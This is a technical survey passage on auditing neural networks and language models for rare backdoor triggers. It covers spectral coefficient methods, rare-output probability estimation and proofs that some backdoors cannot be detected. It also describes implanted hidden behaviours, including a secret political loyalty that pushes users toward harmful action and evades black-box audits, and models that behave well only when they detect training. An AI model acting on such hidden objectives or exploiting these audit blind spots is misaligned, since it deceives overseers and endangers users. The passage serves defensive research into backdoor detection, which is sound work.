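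Another example resembles an accidental trigger. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley from five people on the track. In their version the trolley is already heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, GPT-4o mini wrongly chose "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. The researchers used SPEX to trace part of the error to a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original puzzle, which the model may have been answering instead.

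*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model calls about tenfold. In its experiments, large coefficients came in families. Removing one part from an important combination left another important combination more than 80 per cent of the time. A conjunction always has this property, because every subset of a three-part trigger has an equally large coefficient. Decision trees learn such families easily because they add one condition at a time.

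ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on uniformly random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to the results. It then computes the coefficients of the fitted trees and keeps the largest. In two tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the approximation's accuracy. An optional last step re-estimates these coefficients from the original data. For a text of 256 words, the formula Butler and colleagues used in their tests gives between 4,096 and 16,384 masks.

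The difficulty with rare events returns when a trigger has many separately masked parts. A ten-word trigger survives intact in only one of 1,024 masks, so each of its 1,024 coefficients falls to A/1,024. SPEX with 256 groups could not separate these coefficients either, because its linear rule for assigning combinations to groups puts at least four of them in any group that contains one. Masking whole sentences avoids the problem if the trigger lies within one sentence, because the trigger then survives half the masks.

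The auditor must also start from a prompt that contains the trigger. For p = 10⁻⁶, a random collection needs about 3 million prompts to be likely to include one. Running ProxySPEX on all of them with 4,096 masks each would take about 12 billion model calls, but running the model once on each unmasked prompt would be enough to produce the behaviour. Masking is more useful after someone has noticed a strange reply and wants to know which parts of the prompt caused it.

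### Coefficients for conjunctions

The Möbius expansion replaces parities with ANDs. Write each input bit as 0 or 1, and let the basis function for a set S of bits be their product, which is 1 when every bit in S is 1. With F(S) for the coefficient on S,

f(x) = Σ F(S), summed over all sets S whose bits are all 1 in x.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) illustrates this with the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". In a language model that rates sentiment, "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair has a large positive one. The whole review scores +0.98, and masking "never" lowers the score to −0.96.

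If a trigger requires twenty particular bits to be 1, then h = A·x₁·x₂·…·x₂₀, which has a single Möbius coefficient, of size A. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the parity basis, where an AND of d bits needs 2ᵈ coefficients. If the trigger requires some bits to be 0, each of those bits contributes a factor (1 − xᵢ), so the Möbius expansion has more than one coefficient, but each is still A or −A.

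The coefficient does not shrink with p because the ANDs are not orthogonal. For example, x₁ and x₁x₂ have inner product 1/4 under uniform bits. Parseval's identity therefore fails, and a function with a tiny average square can have a large coefficient.

But a large coefficient is not necessarily easy to measure. The formula for a Möbius coefficient is

F(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |Q|) · f(Q), summed over all subsets Q of S,

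where f(Q) is the output when exactly the bits in Q are 1. For twenty bits, this sum has 2²⁰ terms, and only one of them contains the trigger. If each output has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the error in the coefficient has standard deviation √(2²⁰)·σ = 1,024σ. An error of 0.1 in each log-odds value thus grows to about 100, five times the effect of a backdoor with A = 20. Dividing the sum by 2²⁰ gives, up to sign, the parity coefficient on the same twenty bits with all other bits fixed at 0. The division shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so the larger coefficient is no easier to detect.

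Kang, Butler and colleagues report that the 2024 algorithm for finding Möbius coefficients fails in practice because the basis amplifies noise. SPEX therefore estimates parity coefficients first and converts them to Möbius coefficients if the user wants those. The conversion multiplies by 2 for each bit in the set, so the factor is 8 for a three-part trigger and about a million for a twenty-part one.

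When the outputs are exact, the Möbius expansion allows a very fast search. The faster of Erginbas and colleagues' two algorithms needs on the order of s·d·log(n/d) queries, where s is the number of nonzero coefficients and d is the largest number of bits in any of them. For one trigger of twenty bits among 1,000, with g = 0, this is about 113 queries up to a constant factor. The algorithm first sets every bit to 1, then switches groups of bits to 0 and checks how the output changes. Laboratories pool blood samples on the same principle, to find a few infected people with few tests.

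This takes so few queries because the first input, all ones, already contains the trigger. If the trigger instead requires ten of the twenty bits to be 0, the all-ones input does not set off the behaviour. The trigger then has 1,024 coefficients, half equal to A and half to −A, so they sum to 0. Erginbas and colleagues assume that no such cancellation occurs, because their algorithms discard any group of coefficients whose sum is 0.

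### Averages of higher powers

Averaging a higher power of h gives more weight to rare, large values. Let ‖h‖ᵣ again be the r-th root of the average of |h|ʳ under D. Since h is zero outside T,

‖h‖ᵣ ≤ A·p^(1/r),

with equality if |h| = A throughout T. For p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.001A at r = 2 and 0.25A at r = 10. As r grows, it approaches A, the maximum of |h|.

The auditor still has to sample the trigger to estimate any of these averages. A sample of 100,000 inputs misses it about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 0 for every r. If the sample includes at least one triggered input, the estimate at r = 10 is at least 0.32A, while the true value is 0.25A. When |h| = A throughout T, the variance of |h|ʳ is about 1/p times its squared mean for every r, so raising r does not reduce the number of samples needed.

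The auditor must also know g to compute h. Averaging higher powers of f itself reveals only unusually large outputs. If a score is +5 or −5 on ordinary inputs and 50 on triggered ones, with p = 10⁻⁶, the root-mean-square value rises from 5 to 5.0002, while the value for r = 10 rises from 5 to 12.6. But if a classifier outputs only −1 or +1, every such average equals 1, with or without a backdoor. The maximum of |h| requires no averaging, but an auditor can find it only by finding an input in T.

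### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

An auditor who mainly wants to know whether a bad output can occur may ignore the spectrum and estimate the output's probability directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. They studied one-, two- and four-layer language models on strings of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. They estimated the probability that a particular target token received the highest logit, which made it the model's output.

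Wu and Hilton obtained reference probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. They selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution D′ and corrects for the change:

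P_D(event) = E_D′[1[event] · D(x)/D′(x)],

where 1[event] is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The twenty-bit trigger shows what this can gain. If D′ matches each bit with probability 0.9, then 12 per cent of samples contain the trigger, and each of these counts as 7.8·10⁻⁶. A hundred samples estimate the true probability of 2⁻²⁰ with a standard error of about 27 per cent. If ten of the guesses are wrong, even 65,536 samples will almost certainly miss the trigger, and the estimate will be 0. The method is still correct on average, but only because it would produce an enormous overestimate on the very rare occasions when it found the trigger.

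Wu and Hilton tested two ways of choosing D′. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, and makes helpful tokens more likely. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) samples whole inputs by a random walk weighted towards those with a high target logit, so it can also use interactions between tokens. Both methods depend on the logit rising as inputs get closer to causing the event. A backdoor with a sharp trigger may not provide this signal, because an input with nineteen of the twenty trigger bits correct produces the same output as it would in a network without the backdoor.

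Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for inputs that trigger it. In Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the analyst runs the model on ordinary inputs and collects the final activations, from which the model computes its logits. QLD splits each activation into a component along one direction, chosen to favour the target token, and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder as if the two were independent, so 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. QLD needs only about 1/√p samples to detect an output of probability p when both parts contribute equally to it, but about 1/p, the same as ordinary sampling, when one part alone determines it.

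Parulekar and Liu proposed a successor in July 2026, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 final activations and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It sets a threshold that about 40 per cent of them exceed, discards the rest and copies the remaining activations until there are 2,000 again. It then proposes 900 small random steps for each copy and rejects any that would drop the copy's score below the threshold. The process repeats with higher thresholds until the target has the highest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. At 40 per cent per round, it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

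The table gives the average loss over the three model sizes, where lower is better. The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, after calibration | Parulekar and Liu, symmetric penalty | Parulekar and Liu, heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.57 | | |
| QLD | 1.98 | 56 | 960 |
| ITGIS | 1.66 | 458 | 320,000 |
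| MHIS | 1.56 | 430 | 292,000 |
| GA-AMLS | | 32 | 8,600 |

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beats QLD, but Parulekar and Liu found the opposite. They treated zero estimates differently, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. The formula replaces zeros with a sensible small number. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the QLD code.

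GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth than QLD, which tends to overestimate, but it takes 300 to 400 times as long. QLD's bias helps when underestimates are penalised heavily. Under the symmetric penalty, GA-AMLS's lead is less consistent once Parulekar and Liu remove the tokens with the least reliable reference probabilities. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, 2³² runs produce the event only about four times, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48 per cent.

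GA-AMLS has its own bias, because its random steps follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and the fit may be poor for extreme values. Parulekar and Liu tested this on twelve target tokens with hexadecimal inputs. With a Gaussian fit, 92 per cent of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With the heavier-tailed distribution they normally use, 8 per cent were that low, and none were when they allowed extreme values to occur in several coordinates together. The method may also reach some activations that no text could produce. All the tests used models with at most four layers.

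Wu and Hilton argue that activation extrapolation can work where search fails. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. Searching for an input that gives a particular output would fail, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

QLD and GA-AMLS can miss a planted exception because they use only the final activations on sampled inputs and the last step that turns activations into logits. Suppose a backdoored network and its honest version share that last step and have the same final activations on every input outside T. A sample that misses the trigger then can't distinguish the two networks, and at p = 10⁻⁶, 94 per cent of samples of 65,536 inputs miss it. In those cases, the estimate describes how often ordinary variation would produce the output, which may have little to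 do with how often the trigger does.

### Rare replies and estimates without samples

Other methods from 2026 estimate the probability of a rare reply when replies are sampled at random from the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a fixed query. They make a less safe version of the model by steering, which means adding a vector to its internal activations. They then sample replies from this version and reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can use the less safe version for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest.

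The ideal D′ would contain only harmful replies, in proportion to their original probabilities, but Angell and colleagues note that sampling from it is infeasible. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same obstacle for methods that score unfinished replies by their chance of ending in the event. The perfect score for an empty reply is the probability that the analyst wants to estimate. Learning the score from data is also hard, because ordinary replies rarely contain the event.

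Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without training a separate one. They periodically shift sampling effort towards unfinished replies that look more likely to lead to the rare event, judging by the model's internal activations. In tests on safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

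These methods can find replies that are rare for a given prompt. With a backdoor, the reply may be almost certain when the prompt contains the trigger and almost impossible otherwise. An accurate estimate of its probability for a prompt without the trigger is then close to zero and doesn't reveal the backdoor.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses no samples. It covers multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its algorithms start from the known input distribution and calculate approximately how each layer transforms it, using summary statistics called cumulants and, in the main versions, Hermite polynomials. Parulekar and Liu report that this can outperform sampling even for low-probability events. Because the calculation uses the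 weights, it does not require a sample containing the event. However, the guarantees are for networks with random weights, and someone who plants a backdoor chooses at least some of the weights deliberately.

### Naming the output in advance

An auditor must specify an event before estimating its probability. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. In the two-layer model, GA-AMLS took about 400 seconds per target, so checking every token under one input distribution would take more than seven months. QLD would need about 18 hours. Replies of many words are too numerous to check individually, so the auditor has to describe the harmful ones in general terms, for example by having another model judge each reply.

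The event must also be rare without the backdoor. Suppose a bank's classifier approves 30 per cent of applications, and a backdoor makes it approve one more application in a million. The approval rate rises to 30.0001 per cent, which would not look suspicious even if the auditor could measure it perfectly. The relevant event is the approval of an application that the intended function would have refused, so the auditor again needs to know g, at least for the decisions in question.

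Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. They suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. To avoid false alarms, catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident. The auditor would not need to guess the trigger, but a wide distribution gives any particular trigger very little probability, and the estimate is only as good as the method's ability to detect something that rare.

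Wu and Hilton also point out that importance sampling can use any red-teaming method, meaning any search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, as long as the auditor can calculate the ratios D(x)/D′(x). If the search succeeds, the trigger is common under D′, and the auditor can easily measure its energy and coefficients. Running the network on a few dozen samples from D′ would also show the behaviour directly. A change of measure thus solves the problem of the trigger's low weight only if the auditor can find such a D′, and the designer of a backdoor may be able to make that search infeasible.

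## What is proved about detecting rare changes

A trigger can have almost no effect on the coefficients and still be easy to find. Suppose an auditor suspects that one of a thousand phrases sets off a backdoor, and would recognise the bad behaviour on sight. Running the model once on each phrase is enough to find the trigger, however rare it is under D. A trigger's small weight therefore limits only audits that rely on averages over D.

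Two other limits apply even to auditors who don't use averages. They may run the model too few times to encounter the trigger. Or they may have all the information they need, for example in the model's weights, but too little computing time to extract the answer.

### Too few samples or queries

The missed-sample argument covers inputs drawn from D, and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) extends it to evaluators who choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The proof uses a random rule that puts each input in the trigger set with probability p. Every new query has the same probability p of hitting the trigger, whatever the evaluator has learned from queries that missed. Q queries therefore hit the trigger with probability at most Q·p, the same limit as for the coefficient search.

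Under such a rule the trigger is just as rare for ordinary users, and it becomes common in use only if someone knows it. Srivastava derives this case from a cryptographic assumption, but the assumption isn't needed if the evaluator sees only outputs. A secret password such as the earlier 20-letter string is then enough, even if the evaluator has unlimited computing power.

Language models choose their replies partly at random, so one run per candidate trigger may not be enough. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) considers an auditor with M candidate triggers, of which at most one is real. The number of samples must grow in proportion to M divided by the information in one sample. That information depends on how much the trigger changes the distribution of replies. If a suspicious reply follows 1 per cent of ordinary prompts and 10 per cent of triggered ones,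 the auditor needs on the order of ten samples per candidate.

These results assume that a query without the trigger reveals nothing about where the trigger is. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, show how much the results depend on this assumption. Their auditor has unlimited computing time and a list of H possible backdoored classifiers, each with a different working trigger, and must find the trigger for the classifier being tested. If each query reveals only whether the attempt worked, the auditor needs H − 1 queries in the worst case.

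If the classifier also returns its label when an attempt fails, the number of queries the auditor needs depends on what those labels reveal. Hwang and Seok built two families of classifiers in which the same triggers work and each query returns each label equally often across the family. With H = 48, one family needs 5 queries and the other 15, compared with 47 when the auditor learns only success or failure. In the 5-query family, a failed attempt can reveal one binary digit of the classifier's position in the list. Trained image classifiers gave the same counts. Failed attempts reveal nothing about a backdoor that changes nothing outside T, but real training may leave changes there that help the auditor.

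A detector needs some prior knowledge of the attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work for all data and all attacks. The detector's task in their proof is to determine whether an attacker has replaced part of a training set. Even a detector with access to the training set and the exact distribution of clean data would need about 10³⁷⁰⁰ training examples to guarantee an error rate of 5 per cent on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A detector with access only to the trained model can do no better. The theorem does not rule out detectors for particular kinds of attack.

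### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, give the defender a complete description of the function and ask a narrower question: does this particular input trigger a backdoor? They study classes of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a given architecture, through the following game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an intended function g from the class.
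2. An input x* is drawn at random from D. The attacker then chooses a function f from the same class that differs from g on x*, but differs from g with probability at most ε under D.
3. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives g with a fresh input from D, or f with x*.
4. The defender accepts or rejects the input, and wins by accepting in the first case or rejecting in the second.

The trigger mass p is at most ε. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The method cannot distinguish x* from the fresh input by looking at the input alone, because both come from the same distribution.

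It matters that the attacker chooses g before seeing x*. For example, if the class consists of the functions that equal 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere, and D is uniform, an attacker who saw x* first could choose g to equal 1 on x* and f to equal 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received g or f, it would see a function that equals 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it had.

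For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can receive all 2ᵈ possible patterns of labels from functions in the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's probability of failure is within a constant factor of dε, until that probability reaches 1/2, the failure rate of guessing. Their method fails with probability at most 15dε.

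The method relies on samples that miss the trigger. To check an input x*, the defender draws a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs from D, labels them with the function received, and uses them to predict the label of x*. If the function is f, each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where f and g differ. The other samples have the same labels that g would give, so they lead to predictions of g(x*), not f(x*). The defender repeats this many times and rejects x* if most predictions disagree with the function's output on it.

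This fails when the class is too flexible. If D is spread evenly over d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, an attacker can change the label of one input and obtain a function that looks as normal as g. That input has probability 1/d, so the defender is safe only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

This defender therefore does better when the trigger is rarer. An architecture's VC dimension is at most the number of bits needed to store its weights, because labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2ᵈ different functions. For a trillion weights of 16 bits each, this bound is 1.6·10¹³. Suppose the network gives yes-or-no answers, D consists of random 20-letter strings, and the backdoor changes the answer on just one of them. Then ε is about 5·10⁻²⁹, and the defender fails with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁴. However, the general method takes exponential time, so nobody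 could run it on a network of this size.

### Defenders with limited computing time

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can use labelled examples to find, with high probability, a function that is right on most inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. The defender uses the efficient learning algorithm to make the predictions.

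The converse is false, at least in a model where all programs can consult the same random function. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random-looking functions in this model, each with one input whose label is set separately. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but a defender can find the input with the special label by reading the function's description. It is not known whether any natural class has the same property.

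For decision trees, reading a function's description can be faster than learning the function. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. For uniform inputs, the defender only has to look at the leaf's depth, which is the number of different bits tested on the way to it.

For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender rejects an input if its leaf has probability at most δ/1,000 = 10⁻⁵, which means a depth of at least 17. Ordinary inputs reach such leaves at most 1 per cent of the time, because there are at most 1,000 of them. If x* reaches a leaf of depth a in g and a leaf of depth b in f, the two functions disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Such inputs have probability at least 2^−(a+b), so if ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, a + b must be at least 34. The leaf in g usually has a depth of 16 or less,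 in which case the leaf in f has a depth of at least 18 and the defender rejects x*.

The check can also work for larger triggers. In the earlier example, g copies x₂₁ and a setting of twenty other bits flips the label. A tree computing f must test all 21 bits before giving the flipped label, so the defender rejects every triggered input after one evaluation. False alarms would be a problem in practice, though. In the game, a trigger appears half the time, but if triggers occur once in a million inputs, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger.

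For richer classes, efficient defence may be impossible. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender does essentially no better than guessing, even if the attacker changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n.

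The game also models AI systems that behave well only when they see signs of being in training. Christiano and colleagues note that the analogy is imperfect, because in that case the behaviour arises from training and nobody draws the trigger at random. A defender who trains similar models for comparison may therefore reproduce the behaviour. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues see more promise in defences that examine how a function reaches its output, as the decision-tree check does.

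### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot detect

Judging a whole network without a suspicious input to examine is harder still. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, an attacker can backdoor the output of any training procedure so that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the backdoor through queries. Without the secret key, such an algorithm cannot find any input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. It still cannot find one if the attacker publishes the weights, although it may be able to tell from them that the network contains something suspicious.

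For two kinds of network, they prove that even the weights and training data do not let an efficient test distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one. Both kinds have one hidden layer with random weights:

- **Cosine units,** trained by a method called random Fourier features. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers rests on similar assumptions.
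- **ReLU units,** which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a large, fully connected group of points planted in a random network of connections.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that these backdoors defeat "spectral" defences, which look for unusual directions in data such as activations rather than estimating a function's coefficients. But the theorems cover every polynomial-time test, so they also apply to an auditor who estimates coefficients from a feasible number of runs.

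*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that a backdoor in an obfuscated neural network can also be undetectable to someone who knows the weights. The proof relies on the same two assumptions as the circuit result.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) removed the limit on the auditor's computing time. It considers deep networks that meet three conditions: the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers using random Gaussian weights that training leaves unchanged, the later layers cannot stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

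For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored versions, weights included, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This distance is the most by which a test's probability of flagging a backdoored network can exceed its probability of flagging an honest one. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.01, so even with unlimited computing time, a test of the auditor's single network is at most about one percentage point more likely to flag it if it is backdoored than if it is honest.

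The backdoor in this theorem is a secret change that its owner can add to any input while leaving the network's output almost the same. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm without the secret can find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Exhaustive search could find such pairs, but they very probably exist in networks without the backdoor too, so finding one does not prove tampering. The backdoor is not a rare change of label, so it does not fit the description f = g + h, with h zero outside a small set, and the theorem does not show that a rare label flip can be hidden in the same way.

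Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the earlier cosine-network backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are at least as effective as those the key provides. An auditor could then discover that the network is vulnerable, but not tell whether anyone planted the vulnerability.

### Deciding whether a trigger exists

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies whether a ReLU network has a trigger, regardless of who put it there. The problem specifies the network, the allowed inputs, the positions that the trigger may occupy, a finite set of values for each position, and a target label. The task is to decide whether some choice of values forces the target label on every allowed input. The problem has no input distribution, so the trigger's rarity does not affect the answer.

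Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of yes-or-no problems of the form "is there a y such that, for every z, a quickly checkable condition holds?", and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Here y is the trigger and z is the rest of the input. Certifying that small changes to one input cannot alter its label is easier, because it only involves "for every". So no method can solve the trigger problem with a polynomial number of these certifications unless a widely believed conjecture about these complexity classes is false.

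This is a worst-case result. Assuming the usual conjectures, no efficient algorithm can answer correctly for every network, but the networks people actually train may be much easier. Small triggers are easier to rule out because the auditor can check every possible setting. A patch of nine black-or-white pixels, for example, has 512. The cryptographic theorems, which neither imply the worst-case result nor follow from it, show that an attacker can deliberately produce hard cases.

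Many practical detectors treat the trigger's values as continuous to search with gradients. Wurm gives a small example in which this search would raise a false alarm: it finds a trigger at a value of 1/2, although only 0 and 1 are allowed and neither works as a trigger. Whether the continuous version of the problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard is unknown.

### Which limits apply to a spectral audit

A spectral audit that estimates coefficients from outputs is subject to all three limits, but only the first is specific to averaging.

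| Limit | Audits affected | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Small weight in an average | Spectral audits and other averages under D | Checking outputs one by one, or a distribution that often includes the trigger |
| Too few samples or queries | All audits that see only outputs | A short list of candidate triggers, clues from other outputs, or access to the weights |
| Too little computing time | All audits, including those that read the weights, when the relevant theorem applies | A simpler class of functions, a small set of possible triggers, or information about how the model was made |

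A backdoor's low weight can help someone remove it without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, assume that the true labels are close to a function with a limited number of large parity coefficients, such as a shallow decision tree. They search the supplied model for large coefficients, using the query method of Kushilevitz and Mansour, and build a new model from those they find. They prove that the new model is essentially the same whether or not the supplied one had a backdoor. The attacker may choose which input to target, which the detection game does not allow.

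In the 21-bit example, the search would again find only x₂₁. A new classifier that takes the sign of this term outputs x₂₁ on every input, including those with the trigger. The procedure would also delete an equally rare legitimate exception.

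## Implanted behaviours in language models, and which hidden objectives are rare

Researchers have implanted many hidden behaviours in language models to test ways of finding them. The experiments below measured how often a behaviour appeared, how far a model's probabilities had moved, or whether an auditor found the behaviour. None measured a backdoored model's coefficients in an orthonormal basis, so they are only indirect evidence about spectral audits. The most relevant experiments use other averages over inputs, in which a rare behaviour should barely show for the same reason.

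*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) includes a small test that is close to a spectral audit. It applied principal component analysis to the activations of a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The two directions of greatest variation separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones when 313 prompts, about a third of the total, contained the trigger, but not when the same model was given only 10 triggered prompts, less than 2 per cent of the total.

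Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well methods detect whether a concept is present. When the share of examples with the concept fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the score for principal component analysis fell from 0.695 to 0.038. The score for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that are mostly inactive, fell from 0.702 to 0.239. Part of this drop comes from the way the score is calculated, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are correct. When real cases are scarce, false detections easily outnumber correct ones.

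### A secret loyalty with a narrow condition

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes a hidden loyalty to one politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit this politician if the user acted on them, the models encourage the user to take harmful action. In other conversations they behave like ordinary assistants.

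The table shows how often the loyalty was active in test conversations. The last column gives each model's average divergence from the original model on ordinary chats.

| Model size (parameters) | Condition present, right politician | Condition absent | Condition present, other politician | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% | 0.0019 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.0043 |
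| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0.0040 |

The conversations in the two middle columns closely resemble the ones that activate the loyalty, so these error rates do not describe ordinary chats.

Lamerton and Roger then tested five black-box techniques, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In one, the auditor asks the model directly about its loyalties. In others, the auditor writes the beginning of a reply for the model to finish, or lets the model write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each level of prior knowledge.

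No technique detected the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or when the auditor knew the activating condition but not the politician. These two cases covered 1,350 replies across the three models. When the auditor knew the politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of replies, and no other technique exceeded 13 per cent.

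Knowing the condition probably helped so little because the chat must also concern the right politician to trigger the loyalty. Suppose one chat in 10,000 contains suitably extreme views, and one in 1,000 of those concerns this politician, so the trigger mass is 10⁻⁷. An auditor who learns the first condition can raise it to 10⁻³, which is still far too small to expect a trigger in 30 replies.

The 0 per cent result is based on only ten handwritten prompts per technique, with three replies sampled for each. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with the model. Petri did not activate the loyalty either until it was given the politician's identity. When it was also given the condition, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three models. However, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking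 replies in 70 per cent of such conversations. Even an auditor who knows exactly what to look for therefore needs the intended function g for comparison.

### Average divergence and spectral energy

The divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is the average of ln(p/q) over positions in the replies and over next tokens drawn from the original model's probabilities, where p is the original model's probability for the token and q is the trained model's. If the trained model halved the probability of every token the original might produce and gave the other half to tokens the original would never produce, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

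A divergence of 0.0043 nats is much smaller, and means that the original model typically gives its own tokens a probability about 0.4 per cent higher than the trained model does. Someone who knew both models' exact probabilities would need about 700 tokens of ordinary replies to reach, on average, odds of 20 to 1 about which model wrote them. They would then know that training had changed the model, but not that it had acquired a loyalty.

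Divergence resembles spectral energy because both weight each input by its probability. If K_T is the average divergence on inputs in T and K_out is the average on all others, then

divergence = p·K_T + (1 − p)·K_out.

Suppose the loyalty changes replies by 5 nats per token and p = 10⁻⁶. It then contributes 5·10⁻⁶ nats to the average, about a thousandth of the measured 0.0043. Neither term in the average can be negative, so a true average of 0.0043 nats would allow a change of 5 nats on as many as one token in 1,200. If the sample contains no chats from T, the measured figure does not include the loyalty's effect.

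When all the changes are small, twice the divergence is approximately the average squared change in log-probability, so 0.0043 nats corresponds to an energy of about 0.0086. This approximation fails for large changes. Suppose a backdoor moves half the probability to a reply that the original model would almost never give. The divergence is 0.69 nats however unlikely that reply was, but the squared change in the reply's log-probability can be in the hundreds. Divergence is also a single number covering every possible next token, while a coefficient describes one chosen output and one basis function. The auditor can estimate a coefficient without the original model.

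The small divergences have another explanation besides the rarity of the condition. Lamerton and Roger trained the models to stay close to the original on ordinary chats. Their figures show that a model can do this and still have the loyalty, but they don't show how large the divergence would be without such training. Three further models with 7 billion parameters had divergences of 0.021 to 0.024 nats, about five times that of the first. Yet their loyalty was active slightly less often, in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of suitable conversations, so average divergence was a poor guide to the strength of the loyalty.

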